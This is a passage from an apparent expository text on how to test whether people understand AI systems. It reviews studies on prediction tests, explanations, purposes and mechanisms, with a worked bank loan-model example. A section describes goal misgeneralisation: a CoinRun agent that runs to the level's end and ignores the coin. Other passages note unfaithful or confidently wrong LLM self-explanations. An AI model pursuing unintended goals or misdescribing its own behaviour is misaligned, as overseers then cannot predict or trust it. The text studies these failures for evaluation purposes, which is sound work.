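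So the two measures agreed fully in only one of the four experiments. This supports testing both, but it doesn't prove that players had skills they couldn't describe, because the feeding score has a weakness too. A player could gain shubs by copying the better meal from the feedback into the next round, without noticing which plant had made the difference. A final round without feedback, with the goal of shrinking the pack, would have helped to separate copying from understanding. The equivalent test for the loan officer is to take away her list of recent refusals and ask what would cause the model to refuse someone it had approved.

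### When predicting the system is not the job

Even a well-designed prediction test may not show how people will perform when they use the system in their work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a prediction test and a decision test with nearly the same materials. Both used 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 of the plates. Its explanations showed either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the questions.

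In the prediction test, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Asked which version they would rather use to assess food, 62 per cent chose the one that showed similar plates.

In the decision test, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Those without any help were right 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those who saw the AI's recommendation were right 68 per cent of the time, and an explanation raised this to 74 per cent. This time 63 per cent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although that explanation made people worse at catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people gave the correct answer 48 per cent of the time with ingredients and 63 per cent of the time with similar plates.

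A developer who relied on the prediction test would have concluded that the two explanations were equally useful. This was roughly true for average accuracy, which did not differ reliably between them on the decision test either. But the prediction test did not reveal the difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes, which is probably what an employer would care about most. That difference is based on only three mistakes per person for each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report the same main results.

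They suggest that the tests differed in how much attention people had to pay. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but someone judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a further study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction test. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely. Asking officers to talk through their decisions may therefore help them learn, but it will give their trainer a poor idea of how they normally behave.

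The 74 per cent should also be compared with the AI's own accuracy. The AI was right about 18 of the 24 plates, so a person could have scored 75 per cent by accepting every recommendation without reading the explanations. The explanations helped people do better than those who saw only recommendations, but on average people who had both did no better than the AI alone.

Mueller and colleagues summarise an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 1,250 participants, that supports the same conclusion. Participants saw a model that estimated apartment prices from either two or eight features, with its weights visible or hidden. Kuhl and colleagues report that people found it easier to predict the estimates of the clear models with few features, but they did not follow those estimates more closely, and they were less able to notice when a clear model had made a mistake. An officer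 who passes a forward simulation test has shown that she can predict the model's decisions, but the bank has to put some bad decisions among her ordinary work to find out whether she will notice the model's mistakes.

### Predicting language models from their own explanations

The loan model gives one of two answers and always follows the same rule. A language model can answer almost any question and explain its answers, although its explanations may be unfaithful. Prediction tests can show whether such explanations are useful anyway.

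Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer and a related follow-up question, and asked them to predict the model's answer to the follow-up. One pair of questions was "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" People made predictions with and without the model's explanation. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer, not give their own opinion. The distinction matters because someone who knows a lot about cheetahs can often predict a well-informed model's answers without knowing anything about the model.

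The explanations improved the predictions of both people and the other language models that Hong and Roth also used as judges. A weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. The model's step-by-step working helped about as much as a justification it wrote after answering.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the follow-up questions. Some added a fact that made the answer easier to guess, and the stronger judge got 62.7 per cent of those right before it saw any explanation, which left less room for improvement. The weaker judge got only 40.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, probably because judges could decline to predict. If so, some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to answer. Hong and Roth also checked how often judges repeated the model's first answer. A tester should include enough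 follow-ups whose answers differ from the first to make this strategy fail.

The human part of the study used explanations from GPT-4, which is several generations old, and two other papers disagree about whether explanations from newer models help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one language model tried to predict how another would respond to altered cases, such as the records of patients who might have heart disease. Explanations improved its predictions for every model in the study. A model's own explanation also contained information that an outside observer could not have provided. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two models without special training did not help any of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific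 claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong.

The choice of cases may account for much of the disagreement. *Would this change your answer?* studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. When a model behaves sensibly, a sensible explanation will often predict its behaviour, even an unfaithful one like Claude's story about carrying. Mistakes are a harder test, and a more relevant one for anyone supervising the model.

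Both papers used programs as predictors, so neither shows what people would do. The results from *Would this change your answer?* are also a warning to developers who use a cheap language model in place of human participants, because an explanation might pass when tested on a weak predictor but mislead a better one. Whether expert and inexperienced people differ in the same way remains to be tested.

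### Giving credit for near misses

Marking each prediction right or wrong can hide what a person knows. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 4 and refuses the application. One officer estimates the score at 6 and predicts an approval, while another estimates it at −20 and predicts a refusal. Only the second officer gets the decision right, but the first has a much better grasp of the model. The trainer would discover this if she asked for the score as well as the decision.

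The problem gets worse as the number of possible outputs grows. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict the moves of an AI that tried to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. Someone guessing at random on an empty board would be right less than 3 per cent of the time. If nearly everyone fails, researchers can't tell a useful explanation from a useless one. In the strategy game StarCraft, a player may have around 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at each step, so predicting the exact action is hardly possible.

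Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit for wrong predictions based on how the AI rates its options. For example, if the AI rates its chosen square at 0.90 and the square a participant predicted at 0.88, she deserves nearly full marks, because the AI almost made that move. If it rates her square at 0.10, she deserves very few. With this method, no expert on the game has to decide which mistakes are close, but the AI must provide these ratings, which many commercial systems do not.

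Partial credit makes comparison with a control group more important. Someone who is good at getting four in a row will tend to name strong moves, and a competent AI will rate those moves highly. She could therefore earn a lot of credit without having learned anything about the AI, and researchers could detect this only by comparing her score with those of similar players who never saw the explanation.

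## Testing whether the person grasps what the system is for

A loan officer could predict every score the loan model gives without knowing what the bank uses the scores for. She might think they measure how much profit a customer brings in. No prediction test would reveal this mistake, because the model gives the same scores whatever their purpose. The mistake would matter if someone asked her whether the bank could use the model for something else, or whether a surprising result was a fault.

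Someone who understands a model's purpose should be able to apply what they know about it to other systems that do the same job. They should also be able to tell success from malfunction, which Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue nobody can do from knowledge of the causal process alone. And they should expect the goal to stay the same when the means change, just as Romeo still tries to reach Juliet when a wall blocks his way. A trainer can turn each of these abilities into test questions, but must first decide which purposes count as right answers.

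### Purposes and lucky effects

A thing can be useful for something without that being its purpose. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, studied when people accept a purpose as the reason for a feature. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories, including one about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves. Tourists like the large caves because they echo. In one version, Sally enlarges her caves to make them echo more. In another, she notices that large caves are popular but doesn't know why, and enlarges the rest. In a third, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer.

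The students then judged whether "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a true answer to why Sally's caves are large. When she had wanted the echoes, 86 per cent accepted it, compared with 50 per cent when she had only followed the tourists' preferences and 17 per cent when the enlargement was an accident. Stories about a cat's ears and a satellite dish produced much the same pattern, so the students' judgments depended on how the feature came about, whatever the kind of object.

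These results partly support Larry Wright's view that a function explains a feature only if it helped to bring the feature about. But half the students rejected the explanation when Sally merely followed the tourists, even though the echoes had helped to bring about the large caves in that story too. They probably understood the story. When Lombrozo and Carey asked 32 other students about similar stories, 81 per cent agreed that the feature would probably not have come about without its useful effect, but only 53 per cent accepted the effect as an explanation.

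The students also seem to have wanted the process to follow a general pattern. Natural selection has no designer, yet 94 per cent accepted that a species of lemur has large eyes because they are better for catching bugs. In another experiment, people read about a breeder who engineered gophers with pointy claws because such gophers sold well, and who did not know that the claws helped to destroy weeds. Weeding was accepted as the reason for the claws by 58 per cent of those who read only this story, and by 81 per cent of those who had first read two similar stories about the same breeder. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that explanations serve to pick out information that will help with later predictions and interventions, and a cause that operates only once helps little with either.

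When Sally followed the tourists, she was in much the same position as a developer who trains a neural network. Training keeps the changes to the weights that improve the results, and often nobody knows why they do. People new to machine learning may therefore disagree about whether a useful effect explains a feature of the network, even if they agree on the facts.

The trainer should accept a stated purpose for a feature of the loan model only if that purpose was part of the reason the feature was added. Suppose a programmer copied the missed-payments term from an old program by mistake, and the term happened to identify bad risks. The answer "It's there to identify bad risks" would be false, even though removing the term would do harm. The answer would become true in a sense if the bank noticed that the term identified bad risks and kept it for that reason.

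### From speckled plants to loan models

An explanation can affect which other things a person expects to be similar. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, tested this with 252 online participants, who each read about one invented organism or artefact. Some read about the narp, a speckled plant. A gene called XP2 causes the speckles, which attract butterflies that help with pollination. Participants then explained in a sentence why narps are speckled. They could mention the gene, the butterflies or both, and they mentioned the function more often.

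Participants next read about two other speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene as narps, but their speckles provide camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their speckles attract butterflies, as those of narps do. Participants then learned new facts about narps, such as that their speckles are very dense, and rated how likely each fact was to be true of tomas and of laks, from 1 (very unlikely) to 9 (very likely).

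People who had explained a feature by its function gave higher ratings to things with the same function:

| Average rating | Organisms | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, person had mentioned the function | 5.83 | 6.37 |
| Same function, person had not | 4.97 | 5.35 |
| Same mechanism, person had mentioned the mechanism | 5.34 | 6.39 |
| Same mechanism, person had not | 4.80 | 6.34 |

The differences for mechanisms were too small to be reliable. Everyone had read both the cause and the function, so the differences for functions can't come from what people were told. But participants chose their own explanations, and people who already thought laks resembled narps may have been more inclined to mention butterflies.

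In a second experiment, with 484 people, Lombrozo and Gwynne gave the same facts as before but chose the explanation themselves. They told one group that narps are speckled because of the gene and the other that they are speckled to attract butterflies. The group with functional explanations gave things with the same function an average rating of 6.07, compared with 5.69 in the other group. Ratings for things with the same mechanism were about equal (5.57 and 5.67).

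The participants then explained two new things in their own words, and tended to give the kind of explanation they had just read, even when the examples were organisms and the new things were artefacts. The effect on their later ratings was weaker. A leaflet whose worked examples all use the loan model's formula may likewise make officers more likely to think about mechanism, even when they are asked what the model is for.

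The main effect was only about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, and Lombrozo and Gwynne excluded another 224 people, most of them for leaving answers blank. They had not expected functions to matter more than mechanisms, and they suggest that one reason is that participants found butterflies easier to understand than invented genes. They also found no sign that reasoning from functions reduced reasoning from mechanisms, or vice versa, although Vasilyeva and colleagues later found some evidence that the two compete in people's ratings of explanations.

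The ratings show which way people lean, but they can't show who is right, because nothing in the story settles whether laks have dense speckles. For an AI system, a trainer can choose facts for which there is a right answer. She could describe two other systems to her officers. One uses the loan model's exact formula to choose customers for a credit-card mailing. The other is a rival bank's neural network, which decides whom to lend to. She then asks whether two facts about the loan model also apply to them:

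| Fact about the loan model | Same formula, used for a mailing | Neural network, used for lending |
|---|---|---|
| An extra 10,000 of income makes up for an extra 15,000 of debt | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Staff should check its results against who repaid | No | Yes |

The first fact depends on the weights, since both amounts are worth three points. The second depends on the purpose, because a bank should judge a mailing by who took out a card. An officer who gets only the first row right probably knows the formula but not what the score is for. The trainer still needs a comparison group, because an officer may get the second row right from general knowledge of banking alone.

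### Success, malfunction and a change of means

To test whether an officer can tell success from malfunction, the trainer needs cases in which following the rule and serving the purpose come apart. Here are three:

- A retired customer has an income of 15,000, no debts, no missed payments and savings of 500,000. She scores 4.5, and the model refuses her.
- A customer with an income of 100,000 and debts of 130,000 scores 30 − 26 = 4, and the model refuses him.
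- A customer with a score of 14 gets a loan, loses her job and stops paying.

In each case, the officer says whether the model has failed to do its job. The retired customer's refusal is a failure, because she could easily repay the loan but the formula leaves out savings. An officer who knows only the formula will say that the program worked correctly, which is true but doesn't settle whether the model did its job. The second refusal serves the bank's purpose, though it is surprising if one looks only at income. The third customer's default is bad luck, not evidence of a fault, because the model is meant to find people who are *likely* to repay, and some of them won't. Defaults by many customers with high scores would be evidence of a fault.

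For a change of means, the trainer could say that the bank will lose access to records of missed payments next month and that the program will read the empty field as zero, then ask what the bank and the model will each do. The bank still wants its money back, so it will probably look for another sign of unreliable borrowers. The model will score everyone as if they had never missed a payment, so the applicant who was refused with a score of 4 will now score 8 and get the loan.

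An officer who expects the model to find another sign on its own assumes that it has the bank's goal. She would be wrong about this model, but she might be right about a system that can choose different actions to reach the same result.

### Purposes that merely sound right

People can find a purpose convincing without knowing anything about a feature's history. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, argue that people often rely on how well the feature's form suits its supposed function. The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, uses its long, thin middle finger to pull grubs out of logs. The finger suits the task so well that this explanation of its purpose is persuasive before anyone has studied the animal's evolution. Relying on fit is usually sensible, because a good fit seldom arises by chance, but it can mislead. Noses are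 well suited to holding up glasses, though they didn't evolve for that purpose.

In one of their experiments, 201 adults rated explanations of the traits of invented animals, such as the large paws of the yugren. All the explanations appealed to natural selection, in varying detail. Some also gave the trait's function, which for the paws was balancing on rocky ground. When an explanation left out the function, people were more satisfied if it gave more detail about the process. When it included the function, the amount of detail made no reliable difference. However, the ratings with a function were already close to 6 out of 7, so there was little room for detail to raise them.

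Liquin and Lombrozo avoided this problem in a second experiment by asking 178 adults to compare a more detailed explanation with a less detailed one. Stating the functions weakened the preference for the detailed explanation by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale, and saying that each trait "serves an important function", without naming the function, weakened it by 1.1 points. Adding other information had no reliable effect. In later experiments, ratings of fit best predicted how good an explanation seemed. People were also more likely to accept a scientifically unwarranted purpose if it fitted well, whether or not they had to answer quickly.

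If explanations of AI have the same effect, a leaflet could lead staff to accept a weaker explanation of the mechanism just by mentioning a purpose. Staff could also believe in a false purpose for years if it fits what they see. Suppose the loan program takes 40 seconds to produce a decision because the bank's server is slow. Staff could easily believe that the delay is meant to give them time to check the form.

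The trainer should include some purposes that sound right but are false, and some that nobody could confirm from the leaflet. Officers also need the option to answer "the leaflet doesn't say". Otherwise they can score well by choosing whichever answer fits best.

### Working out a game-playing agent's goal

The bank can tell its officers what the loan model is for, but when a system has learned its behaviour by trial and error, people may have to work out its goal by watching it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people do this. XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward over time.

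They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. A third earned points for staying alive. The last lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw scenes from the game, with an explanation of what an agent was doing, and chose its goal from the four. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, so guessing would give 25 per cent correct:

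| Explanation | What the participant received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar case from training | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next move | 22.5% |

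The video was the only explanation that did better than chance for all four goals, but people who watched the dot-eating agent still chose pills and ghosts slightly more often than dots. Expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was losing lives. People identified its goal 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues point out that this agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants only had to look for a minus sign.

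The sentence about the next move seemed to help with the agent that was trying to survive, where people scored 46.5 per cent. But people chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers to these questions, so they would have scored 36 per cent on that agent if they had chosen survival just as often with no insight.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. People thought that the dot-eating agent and the agent trying to survive were both hunting pills and ghosts, that the agent hunting pills and ghosts was trying to survive, and that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that such maps work only if people and the network treat the same things as important for the same goal. A person who sees dots highlighted will tend to think that the agent is trying to eat them, but the dots may affect its next move for some other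 reason.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, a wrong answer would have been the most common for all four goals about a third of the time. The most convincing case is the agent that was losing lives, for which 37 of 100 answers were dots and no other goal got more than 25. It's fair to conclude that the map didn't help people and may have misled them about at least one agent.

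The study had no group that saw the scenes without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any of the explanations helped, even the video. But the ranking makes sense, because the two best explanations covered a stretch of time, while the two worst covered only a single move. Romeo's first step towards the wall, for example, would look the same whether his goal was Juliet or the wall.

### The coin at the end of the level

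Towers and colleagues marked an answer correct if it named the reward they had used in training. This was convenient because they knew the reward exactly, but it assumes that each agent had learned to pursue what its reward measured.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that this assumption can fail. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident on the way.

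In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Earlier research had mostly studied systems that stopped behaving sensibly when conditions changed. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a web page about a separate project, shows this failure in its own version of CoinRun, using videos that its makers say they hand-picked. The reward was correct, since it came from the coin and not from the end of the level. But in training, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the end of the level would have behaved identically, so they would have received the same reward.

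CoinRun is a simple game, and moving the coin was enough to expose the problem. The later Ms. Pac-Man results suggest that people would struggle to spot it from an explanation. The most successful explanation in that study, a video from training, would not help here. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so anyone who watched would reasonably conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

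"What is it for?" can therefore be a question about the designer's purpose, about the quantity that training optimised, or about the goal that the system in fact pursues. Suppose the bank has replaced its formula with a network trained on records of past loans:

| Meaning of "what it is for" | The coin agent | The bank's network |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's purpose | Collecting the coin | Lending to people who are likely to repay |
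| Quantity optimised in training | Reward from the coin | Correct predictions of who missed a payment in the first year of a loan |
| Goal pursued in fact | Reaching the end of the level | Favouring people with permanent jobs |

The bank's network takes no steps towards an outcome, so it doesn't pursue anything as the coin agent does. For such a system, the last row refers to whatever characteristic its scores follow. In this invented example, people with permanent jobs rarely missed a payment in the first year, so the network learned to score applicants by whether they had one. It may misjudge a self-employed applicant who always pays, or borrowers who get into difficulty in the third year.

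Knowing how a behaviour arose won't necessarily reveal the goal the system actually pursues. The agent developed a habit of running right because doing so led to the coin. By Wright's test, "it runs right because that gets the coin" is a good explanation of how the habit arose, and Lombrozo and Carey's students might well have accepted it. But anyone who relies on that explanation will predict the wrong behaviour once the coin moves. Similarly, a fawn raised in a concrete yard will have spots, although they won't hide it there.

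### Which purpose to ask about

A test question should specify what "for" means, because otherwise two people could give different answers and both be right. The trainer should choose the meaning that matters for the person's job.

A loan officer who has to notice bad decisions needs to know the designer's purpose, and the people who commissioned the system can supply the right answers. Somebody who has to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions needs to know the goal it actually pursues. Neither the designers' word nor the training reward is enough to establish that goal, so the trainer has to run the system on cases where the possible goals lead to different behaviour, as Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

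Knowing what quantity a system was trained to optimise, which can be found in the training records, matters most to developers and auditors. A loan officer seldom needs to know it. An auditor who knows that the bank's network learned from first-year payments can see that its training did not reward it for avoiding borrowers who default later, and can test it on such borrowers.

The trainer should ask anyone who supervises a trained system about the designers' purpose and the system's actual goal separately, using the same case. With the coin agent, she could say that the coin is now halfway along the level, then ask what the agent will do and whether its designers wanted that. Someone who answers "it will stop for the coin, and yes" has learned the designers' purpose and assumed that it is also the agent's goal. Someone who answers "it will probably run past the coin, and no" understands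 both.

Often nobody has run such a test. If the only evidence comes from levels with the coin at the end, the right answer to the question about the agent's goal is that we can't tell yet. The trainer should give that answer full marks, and perhaps extra marks to anyone who suggests moving the coin to find out.

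## Testing whether the person grasps how the system works

The researchers who moved the coin changed the level but not the agent. To find out whether someone grasps how a system works, a tester can also ask what would happen if part of the system itself were different.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation should let us answer "what if things had been different?" questions by showing how the result would have changed if the factors it cites had changed. He meant changes to one factor that leave the others alone, except those that depend on it. Woodward was writing about explanations, but Páez and the philosophers he draws on apply the same standard to people.

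### Altering a part of the loan model

A trainer can ask what-if questions about the applicant, such as what would happen if she repaid 10,000. An officer with enough past cases to draw on may answer from memory, but she has never seen a decision by a different model, so her memory is much less help if the trainer alters the rule. The usual rule is S = 3I − 2D − 4M, with a pass mark of 5:

| Alteration | Question | Answer |
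|---|---|---|
| Double the weight on debt | What happens to an applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and no missed payments? | The score falls from 8 to 12 − 8 = 4, and the model refuses |
| Remove the debt term | What happens to a customer with an income of 100,000 and debts of 130,000? | The score rises from 4 to 30, and the model approves |
| Raise the pass mark to 8 | How much debt must an applicant with a score of 4 repay? | 20,000, because she now needs four more points |
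| Double all three weights | What happens to an applicant with a score of 4? | The score becomes 8, and the model approves |
| Double all three weights and the pass mark | Whose decision changes? | Nobody's |

The last two questions are the hardest to answer by guessing. If all three weights are doubled and the pass mark stays at 5, everyone who used to score at least 2.5 will now get a loan. An officer who thinks that only the proportions between the weights matter will say that nothing changes.

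The trainer can also reverse the task by describing odd results and asking what has gone wrong. Suppose an applicant with an income of 40,000 and no debts or missed payments still scores 12, but one with the same income and debts of 20,000 scores 4 instead of 8. The obvious answer is that somebody has doubled the weight on debt. An officer who suggests that the program is counting every debt twice also deserves full marks, since the two faults produce the same score for every possible applicant and someone would have to look inside the program to tell them apart.

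### How it works now and how it came to be that way

All these questions are about the model as it runs today. Someone might also ask how the weight on debt came to be 2. That is a question about causes too, but you can't answer it from the formula.

In *What is a 'mechanism'?*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between two kinds of mechanistic explanation. A constitutive explanation describes how a thing's parts work together. For example, a clock ticks because a motor turns a gear that moves the hands. An etiological, or historical, explanation describes the events that produced the thing. For example, the Grand Canyon exists because a river wore away the rock. For a neural network, a constitutive explanation describes the computation the finished network performs, and a historical one describes its training.

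Joo and colleagues tested which kind of explanation people prefer. They showed 100 adults short animations, such as an owl turning its head almost all the way round, and asked whether they would rather know how the twisting works or how the owl's neck came to exist. People tended to choose how it works. Another 100 adults compared two explanations of each animation and tended to find the constitutive one, about how the thing works, more informative.

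The wording may partly explain the first result, since the caption was about twisting and only one of the questions mentioned twisting. Neither experiment tested what people understood. But the preference gives a trainer a reason to ask about training explicitly, because officers asked "how does it work?" may not think of it.

Suppose the bank uses the network that learned from first-year payments to favour people with permanent jobs. These questions separate its computation from its training:

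| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer makes the finished network ignore whether applicants have permanent jobs. What happens to self-employed applicants? | They lose their disadvantage at once | Computation |
| The bank then trains a new network from scratch on the same records. What happens to them? | The disadvantage probably returns | Training |
| The bank corrects errors in its old loan records this morning. Will this afternoon's decisions change? | No, because the finished network does not consult those records | The difference between them |

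An officer who gets the last question wrong probably thinks the network looks up past borrowers each time it makes a decision. She might then wrongly tell a customer that correcting an old record will help him immediately.

The trainer can check the first answer by altering the network and running it. To check the second, the trainer would have to train another network, which would be cheap for a small bank but extremely expensive for the developer of a large language model. Many questions about training therefore have only probable answers, and a marker should accept an answer that gives a sensible reason and admits doubt.

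### The phaser bank

Answering what-if questions correctly is some evidence of understanding, but an employer will also want to know whether people who grasp a mechanism do their jobs better. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this with a control panel that had a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. Participants had to make one of the lights flash.

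One group of 20 people learned that the panel fired the phasers, a weapon from the television series *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram in which power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, which store energy. The knob selected which accumulator fed the weapon, and each accumulator had its own firing button. Everyone in this group had to pass a quiz on the mechanism. A second group of 20 learned nothing about the mechanism. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for when a part had failed.

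People who knew the mechanism took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 seconds for the others. Over ten procedures they saved about 760 seconds, but they had already spent 1,141 seconds learning how the device worked. If the experiment had ended there, the explanation would have taken more time than it saved.

The benefits were clearer in three later tests, the last a week after the training. Over all three, people who knew the mechanism carried out a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Kieras and Bovair had also made some of the procedures needlessly long. In the final test, people who knew the mechanism took the short cut 48 per cent of the time, and the others took it 16 per cent of the time.

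Knowing the mechanism didn't always help. In one fault, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapon didn't fire. The weapon must have been broken, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. About 80 per cent of the people who had studied the diagram tried it anyway, as did 90 per cent of the others. People who knew the mechanism were also more prone to the mistake of reporting a breakdown without pressing the firing button, which made up 28 per cent of their errors and 5 per cent of the other group's.

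Kieras and Bovair thought that knowing a mechanism helps when people can use that knowledge to work out what to do. They point out that almost everybody can use a telephone without knowing how the system works, because the procedure is easy to learn by itself. In a second experiment, they taught no procedures and asked ten people to discover them while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the mechanism, and still had the diagram in front of them, found the first normal procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was 7. Four of the other five found a procedure that needed only 5 actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. Over the first two rounds of faults, the group with the diagram averaged 8.8 actions per fault and the other group averaged 16.9.

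By their third round, the people without the diagram needed about as few actions as the others had needed in their second. A tester who saw only this final performance would have found no difference between the groups. The device had so few controls that trial and error eventually worked, which isn't true of most AI systems.

### Which details of a mechanism help

Several things in the explanation of the panel could have helped: an exciting story, the purpose of the device, some invented physics and the connections between the parts. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with 30 people. The groups differed in whether they had the *Star Trek* story and whether they learned which control affected which path of the power, with half the groups receiving each.

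| Average number of actions tried | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls connect | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told how the controls connect | 6.3 | 6.3 |

People who learned the connections without the story did just as well as those who had both. Their diagram used dull names such as "buffer" and "pulser", and nobody told them what the parts did or why the device needed them. People who had only the story read about matter, antimatter and rings of stored energy and passed a quiz on it, but they needed almost three times as many actions as those who knew the connections. They may have done slightly better than people who had learned nothing, but each of these groups had only five people, and the difference was too small to be reliable.

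The group with only the story knew what the panel was for and something about the principles behind it, but they couldn't tell from either which switch to turn. The useful part of the mechanism for this task was which parts are connected to which, which Kieras calls the system topology.

A leaflet about the loan model could easily include irrelevant material, such as a history of credit scoring or a page on how statisticians estimate weights. An officer might enjoy this material, remember it and answer questions about it without being able to help an applicant. The connections she needs for that are all in the three-term rule.

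Another question for the loan officer, based on the short cuts, is which applicants she can be sure the model will refuse when she has read only one line of the form. Only income adds points, so anyone who earns less than about 16,667 cannot reach 5, whatever is on the rest of the form. This isn't in the leaflet, so an officer who works it out has probably understood how the three terms combine.

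### Steering a music recommender

The phaser panel always responded in the same way to the same settings. A system that learns from its user is harder to control. In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues studied whether knowing how such a system works helps people control it. Their 62 participants used a music recommender at home for several days. They could adjust it by rating songs, for example, or by giving it words to prefer or avoid.

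The half who had the longer tutorial learned that the program judged how similar artists were by comparing the words people used to describe them, and that it gave some words more weight than others. This should have helped them steer it, since a rare word such as "Merseybeat" narrows the search much more than "oldies" does. To test people's mental models, Kulesza and colleagues asked six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a given aim, such as getting more music like the Beatles. A correct answer earned more points if the person could also rule out the alternatives.

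People with the longer tutorial scored higher on the first day and when they returned at the end. Kulesza and colleagues assigned the tutorials at random, so this is good evidence that 15 minutes of explanation improved people's mental models. Several days of using the recommender did not reliably improve either group's average score.

The evidence that better mental models helped people steer the recommender better is much weaker. Only the listener can judge whether a playlist suits her, so the study relied on people's own opinions of the results. Neither the longer tutorial nor a high final score was associated with greater satisfaction. People whose scores had improved more since the first day were more likely to think that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, although improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. The relationship between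 improvement and satisfaction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These correlations don't show which came first. People whose mental models improved may have steered better as a result, or people who happened to get good playlists may have paid more attention and learned more. Kulesza and colleagues prefer the first account, noting that improvement correlated with making more adjustments in the group with the longer tutorial (0.39) but not in the other group (0.01). But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance. A cleaner test would give everyone the same target, such as a station that plays only slow songs from the 1960s, and count how many adjustments each person needs to reach it.

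### How accurate and how complete

A year later, in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked how much of a mechanism an explanation should describe. They distinguished soundness (how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system) from completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers). Soundness is close to what other researchers call faithfulness.

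The two can be hard to separate. The bank's first leaflet was accurate but incomplete if read as a list of facts that affect the score, and false if read as a rule for calculating it.

The new recommender selected songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of simple questions about features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanation described this voting and showed a sample of the trees. A less sound one described a single tree that approximated the vote, and the least sound mentioned only one feature for each song. Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they showed, and whether they included the program's confidence and a chart of the whole process.

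Seventeen people each saw one of four explanations, which varied in soundness and completeness, and said why they thought the program had chosen each song. Each person's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the top four scores came from people who saw the soundest and most complete explanation. Kulesza and colleagues had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people who received that explanation scored near the bottom. People whose explanation was sound but incomplete also did badly. They seem to have spent their effort on the complicated account of the trees and missed the rest.

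People who were told about only one feature per song found it easier to follow how the program chose artists, but they had the least trust in the explanations they received. One of them couldn't see why the program kept using loudness. She was right to be suspicious, because the program also used other features.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness for people's mental models. Each group had only four or five people, so the finding is suggestive at most. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, because people who had been told more had more correct things to say. Asking everyone the same what-if questions would have been a fairer test.

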